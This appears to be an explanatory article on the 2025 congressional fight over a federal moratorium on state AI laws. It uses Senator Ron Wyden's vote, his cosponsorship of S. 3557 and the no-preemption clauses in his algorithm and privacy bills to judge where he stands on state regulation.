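# Ron Wyden and the 2025 Fight over a Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

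## What the moratorium would have done

Ron Wyden, a Democrat, has represented Oregon in the United States Senate since 1996. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate struck the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Wyden's view is relevant because he has written bills to regulate algorithms and privacy nationally and co-wrote two older laws that limit what states may do.

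The moratorium would have relied on preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law on the same subject. How much it displaces depends on the statute. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add stronger protections. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, gives the Clean Air Act as the model because it left room for California's stricter rules on vehicle emissions. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. For example, the federal medical device law that Thierer (2025) quoted in testimony to a House subcommittee bars states from setting any requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal one.

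Alvarez, who wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, points out that a moratorium suspends state power for a time without needing a federal rule to fill the gap, unlike ordinary preemption, which replaces state rules with federal ones. While it lasted, though, this moratorium would have acted as a ceiling on state regulation with no federal AI standard in place.

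Republicans put the moratorium in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which was a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. But reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which bars provisions extraneous to the budget, including those whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator may object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Most of what happened to the text in June 2025 happened because a nationwide ban on enforcing state laws is not obviously a budget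 matter.

### The House ban

The House passed H.R. 1, the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. Section 43201 would have barred states and localities from enforcing, for ten years after enactment, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Automated decision systems, the widest category, included any computational process built on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making", a definition broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary software. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later warned in a committee memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that the same definition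 could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell's office also listed state laws it expected the moratorium to block. Colorado's 2024 act, not yet in force, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Utah required certain businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. Seventeen states, including Oregon, let residents opt out of profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's finances, health or reliability. The moratorium would have blocked these opt-outs but left most other parts of state privacy laws in force. States could still have passed new AI laws but could not have enforced them.

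The exemptions were narrower than they first appear. A law was exempt if its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its adoption, if it put no substantive requirement on AI beyond what a generally applicable law put on comparable systems, and if any fee was reasonable. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, read the bill more generously, as leaving states free to use fraud and deception laws that do not target AI specifically. A separate exemption, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported as a late change, preserved any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. Cantwell's office read the exemption as not preserving a victim's civil right to sue over a sexually explicit deepfake.

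Under the House text, a state law that violated the ban could not have been enforced for ten years against anyone the ban protected. That was the only sanction, and the state would not have lost any money. The $500 million in the text was for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems.

### The ban becomes a funding condition

Because the ban bound every state whether or not federal money was involved, Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, judged that it would likely have broken the Senate's Byrd rule. Tying the ban to federal spending offered a way around the rule. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, states that the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of an outlay. A free-standing prohibition can't be a condition of a grant, but a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws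 can.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, needed a grant to attach the moratorium to, and chose BEAD, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to connect places that lack good internet service. *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025), by a former chief counsel of the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, explains a detail that was central to the later fight. By the end of 2024 the NTIA had "obligated" all the money, meaning it had legally committed a share to each of 56 states and territories, but they could not draw on most of it without further approvals.

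Cruz released his text on June 5. It added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. In return, every state had to certify that it complied with the moratorium. No BEAD money "may be obligated" to a state that did not comply, and the agency could "deobligate", or take back, that state's grants. The state could therefore lose its existing broadband award as well as its share of the new money. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) contains the full text.

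Under this version, no "eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state or territory, "may enforce" a covered law for ten years, with no reference to whether the state had taken the new money. Alvarez therefore calls it "functionally standalone". Roll Call (2025) reported that it replaced the House's ban with a condition on funding, which the wording does not quite support. Its coverage was otherwise almost the same as the House's, with three changes to the exemptions. Cruz's text named common law, the law judges build case by case, as an example of generally applicable law. It dropped the House's condition that a generally applicable law treat AI no differently from other systems that do comparable work. It also left out the exemption for criminal penalties, which Alvarez says put at risk laws such as a Utah act extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

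### $500 million or $42 billion?

Cruz published a revision on June 25 that renamed the "moratorium" a "temporary pause" but kept its ten-year length. The pause applied only to states to which BEAD money "made available under this section" was obligated on or after enactment. Cruz argued that, because the agency had already obligated the old money, only a state that chose to take some of the new $500 million would be bound. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called it an "optional" programme that would not affect a state's "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection. The revision also set aside $25 million to negotiate purchasing agreements for AI infrastructure. Sources told Axios (2025) that this provision helped the revision through the Byrd rule review.

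Critics thought, for different reasons, that the old money was still at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, accepted that the funding condition itself reached only new money. They objected to the take-back clause, which amended BEAD's existing rules and covered all "grant funds" whatever their source or date. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire award. A state that refused the new money still faced some risk. If the Commerce Department took back its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then granted the money again, the pause would apply to the new grant.

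Cantwell and the Center for American Progress, in its article *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), went further and argued that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute. They also argued that the revised condition now covered spending by "any other subgrantee", meaning the companies that would build the networks. No state had yet committed money to those companies. According to Cantwell's memo, Utah, which had a $317 million award and an AI disclosure law, would have to certify compliance even if it wanted none of the new money, and could not pay any builders until it did. Weiner argued that if Cruz wanted to condition only the $500 million, he could have cross-referenced the subsection appropriating it.

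Cruz's office kept replying that participation was voluntary. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025) reported its concession that states could lose their BEAD funding, but only if they took the extra money. The two sides therefore agreed that a state that took the new money and then broke the pause might forfeit the old. They disagreed about whether a state that refused the new money was also at risk. This matters a lot because the new fund was 1.2% of the size of the old one, and a cautious state would probably have turned it down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have applied the clause, did not help Cruz's case by posting that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", since an optional programme would do that only if every state joined.

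The parliamentarian had cleared the revision, then reopened her review and asked for a rewrite. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced her ruling that the pause could stay so long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz's side redrafted the provision the same day. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the provision, found that the redraft dealt with nearly all of its objections about BEAD. Arnold and Bullock thought on June 30 that the problem remained. They also objected that nothing in the text limited enforcement to the Commerce Department. Courts have let private parties sue under similarly worded federal laws, such as the one deregulating airlines. A company facing a state AI law could probably have done the same, and a right to sue held by a company that is not part of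 the grant is hard to describe as a condition of that grant.

### The compromise and its burden test

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who objected to the moratorium, wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material and her state's ELVIS Act, which guards performers' voices against AI imitation. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on the last version, which cut the pause to five years and named several kinds of law as exempt: unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights in a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The deal, which collapsed within two days, kept the link to BEAD, so a state that took the new money and broke the pause would still have risked its broadband award.

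Much of the opposition to it concerned the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden." The exemption covered generally applicable laws on these subjects that "may address" AI models and systems without such a burden, to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law. A state defending its law would have had to argue both that the law was generally applicable and that it did not weigh too heavily on AI. The clause did not specify how to measure an "undue" burden or what a "disproportionate" one should be compared with.

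Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, applied the test to the ELVIS Act and concluded that it would probably fail. The act bears almost entirely on AI companies because it was written to stop AI imitation. They argued against reading the burden phrase as qualifying only common law, the last item in the list, because a comma precedes the phrase and because common law is general by nature and the least likely item to single out AI. A coalition of more than 130 groups extended the argument to children's safety laws in a statement that Cantwell's office reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Legislators wrote many of those laws in response to algorithms, so they "burden AI systems by design".

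The June 5 text had exempted generally applicable law, including common law, with no burden test. The compromise that replaced it gave such law less protection. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called the compromise "dangerously worse" in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats also circulated.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disagreed, arguing that the new words only spelled out an existing exemption and that the likelier abuse was states presenting AI regulation as general law. That may be a fair prediction of how states would behave, but it does not explain the purpose of the burden phrase if the exemption was meant to work as before.

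### The case for a pause, and the answer

Supporters worried most about a "patchwork" of state rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects endorsements from Cruz's side. In it, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that conflicting rules hit small businesses hardest because they lack the resources to work through them. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said that compliance on "a paper-thin budget" was a complete barrier to entry and that state-by-state regulation was holding the country back in its AI race with China. Several other endorsers spoke more generally of keeping America's lead in AI.

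Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, made the fullest case for the moratorium in September 2025, after it had failed. He argued that because software crosses borders, companies end up following the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so no state can test lighter regulation. This was his objection to the common praise of states as laboratories, where one can try a rule while others watch. He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills, over 130 of them in New York. He could also cite Democratic governors. Jared Polis of Colorado had endorsed a moratorium, and the governors of Connecticut and New York had complained about differing state rules.

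The 1,000 figure counts bills, and many bills never pass, though R Street's commentary on the compromise called them "laws". Alvarez notes that few state AI protections had taken effect. She grants that small firms' worries about cost "may not be baseless", but expects large companies to gain at least as much from a pause.

Alvarez's main objection is that the moratorium "offered no federal protections in return", since it set no minimum standard and created no oversight body. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the compromise for the same reason, calling it "misguided at best" to block the states when Congress had no comprehensive AI package of its own on offer. Opposition extended beyond Democrats and activists. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ten-year version. Supporters of the moratorium often cited the Internet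 Tax Freedom Act, which Wyden co-wrote, as a precedent, but Alvarez answers that it dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation.

The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group that supported the moratorium, said a pause would give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework". No version of the moratorium required Congress to establish one, and the two sides disagreed about why it had not already done so and whether a pause would help. Obernolte blamed the states for the lack of a federal privacy law. He said their legislatures felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and resisted a national one, and that a pause would stop the same thing from happening with AI. Alvarez blamed the companies, which had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them much of the uniformity they now asked for. She argued that conflict between state laws pushes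 Congress to legislate, and that a moratorium would have removed that pressure.

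## Wyden's vote, statements and later signatures

On July 1, 2025, Wyden voted with the 99–1 majority to remove the moratorium. His vote is weaker evidence of his views than that margin suggests, because of how the Senate came to remove the provision. That December he cosponsored a bill to block President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

### How the compromise collapsed

Blackburn backed out of her deal with Cruz in less than a day. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. Cruz seems to have wanted her because her vote could decide the outcome. Democrats and their allied independents held 47 seats, so with all four Republicans they had 51 votes, enough to strike the provision. Without Blackburn they had 50, and an amendment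 fails on a tie.

Opposition continued after the compromise. Cantwell called it "just another giveaway to tech companies". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the burden test might lead to many lawsuits that would create a new patchwork of state rules. In the House, which had passed the bill by a single vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, and other members threatened to vote against the final version if it contained the AI language.

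On the night of Monday, June 30, Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Cantwell had already introduced the same amendment with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, but it had no Republican sponsor until Blackburn joined.

The Senate reached the issue after 4 a.m., during a long series of votes on amendments. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz called up the compromise, amendment 2602, and said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Cruz said it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out a couple of hours earlier, and he blamed "outside interests", including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed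 out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, since many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A voice vote would not have recorded how Wyden or any other senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

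Her amendment, number 2814, read only "Strike section 40012." In arguing for it, she said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI imitations of performers, while the states had acted. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in record vote 363. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it. Official records list the vote under June 30 because the session had begun that day. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day without the moratorium, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports.

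### Wyden's part in it

All 100 senators voted and Tillis cast the only nay, so Wyden voted to strike.

Wyden did not sponsor the amendment. Blackburn offered it for herself and Cantwell, and the Congressional Record (2025) lists three senators who added their names that day: Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), from a privacy group that opposed the moratorium, also credits Susan Collins, but not Wyden.

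Wyden had no committee role in the provision because it came from the Commerce Committee, on which he does not sit. Cantwell led the Democratic opposition from that committee. As part of that effort, the committee's Democrats asked in a June 11 letter for a markup, a meeting at which members could debate and amend the text.

As the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes, Medicare and Medicaid, Wyden was busy with other parts of the bill. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists two motions he made that session to send the bill back to Finance, both defeated 47 to 53. Shortly before the AI vote, he was on the floor opposing an amendment to deny unemployment benefits to people who had earned a million dollars or more. He did not speak on the moratorium, but that is weak evidence of how much he cared about it. The Senate had allowed two minutes of debate before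 each roll call, divided equally, and only Cruz and Blackburn spoke on the AI provision.

### What the vote shows

Cruz also voted yes, but he had just told the Senate that the compromise was good, so his vote did not mean he thought states should be free to regulate AI. After Blackburn withdrew her support, he probably lacked the votes to keep the provision, and his supporters had little reason to go on record for it when it was likely to fail.

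The Center for American Progress drew a similar conclusion in November 2025. It attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had built the provision to satisfy the reconciliation rules, and warned against thinking that almost all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. The center opposed the moratorium, so a less cautious reading of the 99–1 vote would have helped its case. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also noted that hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

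Wyden's aye is better evidence of opposition to the moratorium than Cruz's. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), Democrats were united against it while the result was still in doubt, and a handful of Republicans decided the outcome. Wyden would very likely have voted the same way if the vote had been 51–49, so it is fair to say that he opposed this moratorium.

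His reasons are harder to establish. A senator could have voted to strike the moratorium because states ought to regulate AI, because it offered no federal protections in exchange, because it put broadband grants at risk, or because it did not belong in a budget bill. Wyden also opposed the bill as a whole, so he had no support for the rest of it to weigh against his vote. A senator willing to override state AI laws with a strong federal statute could have voted the same way. Cantwell, who led the opposition, said afterwards that the result would let the Senate work on "a new federal framework".

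### Wyden's own words

A statement from Wyden on the moratorium would help to separate these reasons. A search found none, but it did not cover all of his press releases, so he may have made one.

On June 3, 2025, a senator attacked the House ban as "a sledgehammer over a scalpel" and promised to raise a point of order against it under the budget rules. The Congressional Record prints the speech, *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), under the name of Jeff Merkley, Oregon's other senator. Wyden did not give the speech, and Merkley probably did not either, because the speaker mentions having written the AI Civil Rights Act, which is Markey's bill.

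Wyden's closest comment on the subject concerns a different law, Section 230, the 1996 provision he co-wrote that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He discussed it in February 2026 with KLCC, a public radio station in Oregon. Ziegler (2026) reported that Wyden wanted to clarify how it applies to tools such as Grok, Gemini and Copilot. He said it does not protect them, because they create content instead of hosting other people's. "No, it's not Section 230 because all the new communication is generative," he said.

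Section 230 blocks many claims under state law as well as federal law, so if it does not cover chatbots, states have more room to hold chatbot makers liable. Cantwell had called the Blackburn-Cruz compromise "Section 230 on steroids" because she thought it would give AI companies new protection from lawsuits and state regulation. Wyden's remark suggests that he did not want Section 230 itself to protect them either. But he was explaining what an existing law covers, and he did not say in that remark whether Congress should pass a new law to override state AI rules.

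### Trump's order and the bill to defund it

Supporters of the moratorium kept pushing for it after July. Cruz promised to bring it back in another form, and the administration complained in its AI Action Plan of states with "burdensome AI regulations". Late in 2025, Republican leaders considered putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill, then left it out. It is unclear whether Wyden joined the opposition to that attempt.

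On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws, which a president can't repeal.

The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws were to lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks. Cruz had used the same kind of pressure in June, but the order applied it to a narrower set of funds and without a vote in Congress. The order also told other agencies to consider conditions on their discretionary grants.

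The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. It asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. It directed the president's advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except on some subjects such as child safety and the states' own purchases of AI.

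Wyden cosponsored the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, S. 3557, which was introduced six days later. Its single operative sentence denies federal funds for carrying out the order, a common way for Congress to stop an executive action without repealing it. Under the bill, the Justice Department could not pay lawyers to sue states under the order, and the Commerce Department could not spend money on compiling its list. Companies could still sue over state laws.

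Wyden's cosponsorship of S. 3557 is stronger evidence of his views than his July vote, because he chose to cosponsor the bill, whereas the roll call required every senator present to take a side. The bill dealt only with the order, so his support can't have been a protest against a budget bill he disliked for other reasons. His support is good evidence that he objected to the administration using lawsuits and grant conditions to weaken state AI laws.

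The title of S. 3557 is broader than its text, which gives the states no new right and does not limit what Congress may preempt. A senator could support the bill because they believe states should have the last word on AI, or because they believe only Congress may overrule the states and the president was trying to do it alone. A senator with the second view could later vote for a federal statute that preempts state laws. Cosponsoring another senator's bill also carries little political risk, particularly for a member of the minority party when the bill has little chance of passing.

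It is also unclear whether Wyden has backed the GUARDRAILS Act, a later Democratic bill on the same side of the dispute.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 the debate shifted from only blocking state AI laws to replacing them as part of a federal AI law. In March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's support for a temporary override is a reason not to infer Wyden's view from his party.

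A Senate draft went further in federal regulation of AI. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report in September, negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The Senate draft would test Wyden's view much better than the 2025 moratorium did. A senator who opposed the moratorium because it put nothing in place of the state laws might accept the draft if its federal rules were strong enough, but one who thinks states should always be free to go further would still have to oppose it. No statement of Wyden's position on this draft, the Obernolte-Trahan draft or the White House framework has turned up.

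He may not have had to take one yet. Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) concluded that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly act on before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

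The disagreement over preemption was still unresolved in October, when the libertarian Cato Institute responded to Cantwell's framework for frontier AI (the most advanced models). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute".

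## What Wyden's own bills say about state law

Wyden's main bills on algorithms and privacy would set national rules without displacing state ones. He introduced the latest, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (S. 2164), on June 25, 2025, the same day Cruz published his "temporary pause" and six days before the Senate struck the moratorium. Seven other Democrats cosponsored the bill, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

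Wyden was working on the bill before the moratorium was proposed, although the dates make it look like a reply to Cruz. He spoke at an advertising industry meeting early that year, months before the House passed its ban, and AdExchanger's *Senator Ron Wyden* described the bill as his current focus.

### How the Algorithmic Accountability Act would work

S. 2164 would require companies to test the software they use for important decisions about people and to report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. The bill defines an automated decision system as any software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", except background infrastructure such as web hosting. The House moratorium defined the term similarly, so the two proposals covered mostly the same software.

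According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2164*, the bill would cover a company that, over the previous three years, averaged more than $50 million in annual gross receipts or had more than $250 million in equity value. It would also cover a company that holds identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices. PolicyRisk's summary adds a lower threshold of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. That threshold seems meant for developers that sell decision software to the larger companies, since the bill also requires testing of systems built for those companies to use.

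The bill applies to "critical decisions", meaning those with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost of, education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or lodging, or legal services. The FTC could add comparable categories by rule. The bill would cover a bank's software for refusing loans, for example, but not a streaming service's film recommendations.

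A company assessing a new system would start by examining the process the system was to replace, including that process's known failures. It would consult its own staff and outsiders, such as representatives of affected groups, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It would measure and compare the system's performance in trials and in real use. As far as it had the information, it would check whether performance differed by race, sex, age, disability or other listed characteristics, alone or in combination. It would also test privacy and security, document where the system's data came from, and examine whether people received notice, an explanation of the result, and a way to appeal or opt out.

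The company would then have to identify likely harms and "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" them. It could leave a harm in place if it recorded its reasons, including the "compelling interest" involved and why it could not serve that interest another way. It would have to complete the assessment steps only "to the extent possible" and explain in writing why any were infeasible. S. 2164 would therefore mostly require companies to investigate and keep records, and would not itself ban a biased system. Colorado's 2024 act goes further by imposing a duty of reasonable care.

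The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary report before first using a new system and every year after that. The summary would cover the tests, the data, the likely harms and what the company did about them. The FTC would use these reports to publish yearly findings and build a searchable public repository, which it would update every quarter. Each entry would name the company and the kind of decision and, where possible, give the data sources and performance measures. It would also link to any instructions for contesting a decision or opting out.

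The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. The agency could then enforce them as it enforces rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general could also sue in federal court on behalf of their residents after notifying the FTC, which could join the case. Individuals would get no new right to sue.

### Section 11

Section 11 of S. 2164, headed "No preemption", would bar courts from reading the bill in a way that would "preempt any State, tribal, city, or local law, regulation, or ordinance". States and cities could keep their existing laws, such as a state's duty of care or a city's audit rule, even where these required more than the FTC did, and could pass new ones. The federal requirements would be a minimum, because a company in a state with weaker rules, or none, would still have to meet them.

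Section 10 instructs the FTC to coordinate with state regulators "to promote consistent regulatory treatment" of automated decision systems, which implies that states would still regulate them.

Section 11 stops courts from reading preemption into S. 2164, but it does not apply to other acts. If Congress had passed both this bill and the House moratorium, section 11 would not have saved any state AI law from the moratorium.

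### One employer under three sets of rules

Suppose an employer with average yearly receipts of $60 million uses software to screen job applicants in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software.

The House moratorium covered localities as well as states, so the city could not have enforced the audit requirement for ten years. Local Law 144 would not have qualified for the exemption for generally applicable laws, because it applies specifically to automated hiring tools, or for the exemption for criminal penalties, because its penalties are civil. The employer could have stopped the audits without risking a city fine, and no federal AI rule would have replaced them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of this outcome across many areas of state law, calling it a "regulatory vacuum". Federal employment discrimination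 law would still have applied, but a rejected applicant might have had less evidence for a claim.

Under S. 2164, the employer would have to do both the federal assessment and the city audit. The bill would cover the employer because hiring is a critical decision, the definition of "consumer" includes any individual, and receipts above $50 million are enough by themselves under both summaries of the thresholds. The employer would test the software, report to the FTC and appear in the repository. Section 11 would keep Local Law 144 in force, and nothing in S. 2164 lets a federal assessment count as the city's audit, though the employer could probably reuse much of its testing. An employer with receipts of $40 million and data on few people would normally have to do only the city audit.

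The result changes if Congress adopts the same federal duties but overrides local law. The SECURE Data Act, a 2026 House privacy bill, offers a model clause. Langworthy Watch (2026), a site that follows one of the bill's cosponsors, quotes section 15 of the bill, under which no state or locality may "prescribe, maintain, or enforce any law" that "relates to the provisions of this Act". A city's bias audit of hiring software surely relates to a federal duty to test that software for bias, so such a clause would override Local Law 144 and leave the employer with only the federal duties. Applicants would lose the city's audit and eventually gain the federal assessment. If the override took effect on enactment and the FTC took its full four years, the employer could have neither duty in the meantime.

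### The Mind Your Own Business Act

Wyden's first comprehensive privacy proposal did not address state law. He released the draft bill on November 1, 2018, when lawmakers were trying to pass a federal law before California's privacy rules took effect in 2020. It would have created a national "Do Not Track" website and let the FTC fine companies for a first offence. Executives who intentionally misled the agency could have gone to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Democrat's draft privacy bill includes prison time for execs* (2018) noted that the draft did not call for federal law to preempt state rules. But the draft did not protect those rules, and courts can find that a federal law displaces a conflicting state law even when Congress has not addressed the question.

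Wyden introduced the Mind Your Own Business Act in October 2019. The law firm Covington's *Wyden Introduces Mind Your Own Business Act of 2019* (2019), which compares the bill with its draft, reports that the bill "does not preempt any state law". The bill also gave state attorneys general enforcement powers and let each state authorise one advocacy organisation to sue. It covered algorithms as well as privacy, requiring impact assessments of "high-risk automated decision systems".

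The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the decision on state law. Peterson-Cassin wrote in *Wyden's Digital Privacy Legislation Is a Good Start* that the bill "rightly allows states to develop their own protections" and accused technology companies of wanting to "kneecap" California's law. The bill had no cosponsors, and LegiScan's *Mind Your Own Business Act of 2019* (2019) shows that it died after the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee.

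Wyden reintroduced the bill in April 2021 with the same wording on state law. Section 14 of the *Mind Your Own Business Act of 2021* reads in full: "Nothing in this Act may be construed to preempt any State law." No later version has been found. S. 2164 has a longer clause that names tribal, city and local law, which removes any argument that "State law" excludes a city ordinance such as New York's.

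### Wyden on state privacy laws

California adopted one of Wyden's ideas before Congress did. In October 2023 it enacted the Delete Act, which lets people make a single request to stop data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) from selling their data. *Wyden Praises Enactment of California Privacy Law* (2023), from the senator's office, describes the act as modelled on a provision of his own bill. "I hope that other states and Congress will follow," Wyden said. He evidently wanted both state and federal laws on the subject, but he did not say whether a federal law should let California go further.

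In August 2026 Wyden wrote to the attorneys general of ten states and to California's privacy agency, "applauding your states for enacting important laws" on online tracking. He wanted them to enforce the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that signals websites not to sell or share the user's data. Some companies honour the signal only from visitors who appear to be in a state that requires it. Wyden objected that these companies often guess the location wrongly, and that residents keep their rights when they travel. He argued that it was most practical for companies to honour every signal.

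If companies did so, people across the country would benefit from a protection that only some states had enacted. Thierer complained about this effect when he defended the moratorium, and Wyden was encouraging it.

The following month he complained to Google, Meta and TikTok that the default settings on their advertising tools could put small businesses in breach of state privacy laws. Wyden accepted, as supporters of preemption argue, that state laws can be hard for a small business to follow, but he asked the companies to make their tools comply automatically and did not suggest removing the laws. His office's press release, *Wyden Urges Google, Meta and TikTok* (2026), called the Mind Your Own Business Act "an inspiration for California's privacy law". State legislatures have done more with his privacy proposals than Congress has, which gives him a practical reason to protect their power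 to legislate.

### Federal privacy bills that would override the states

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), Congress can preempt state privacy laws but has mostly chosen not to, and federal statutes on particular kinds of data, such as health and financial records, generally let states add their own standards. Wyden's no-preemption clauses are ordinary by that measure. However, recent attempts to write one privacy law for most consumer data have included provisions to preempt state laws.

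Cantwell co-wrote the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a House Republican. In a letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a coalition warned that the bill could override state and local laws on many subjects, including AI audits, deletion requests to data brokers, and universal opt-outs. If so, the bill might have displaced the Delete Act, which Wyden had praised eight months earlier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill preempted too little.

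The SECURE Data Act would preempt state law more clearly. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* supports the bill and calls it a "federal ceiling". EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* opposes it on the ground that the ceiling is lower than "the weakest state law". Both groups agree that the bill would stop states from going further.

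Wyden has taken no known position on preemption in either bill. He did not mention it in his letters of August and September 2026, although the SECURE Data Act threatened many of the state laws he was asking others to enforce or obey. His praise for those laws does not show whether he opposes preemption, because a senator could want them enforced today and still accept an equally strong federal law that replaced them.

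### The cost of two sets of duties

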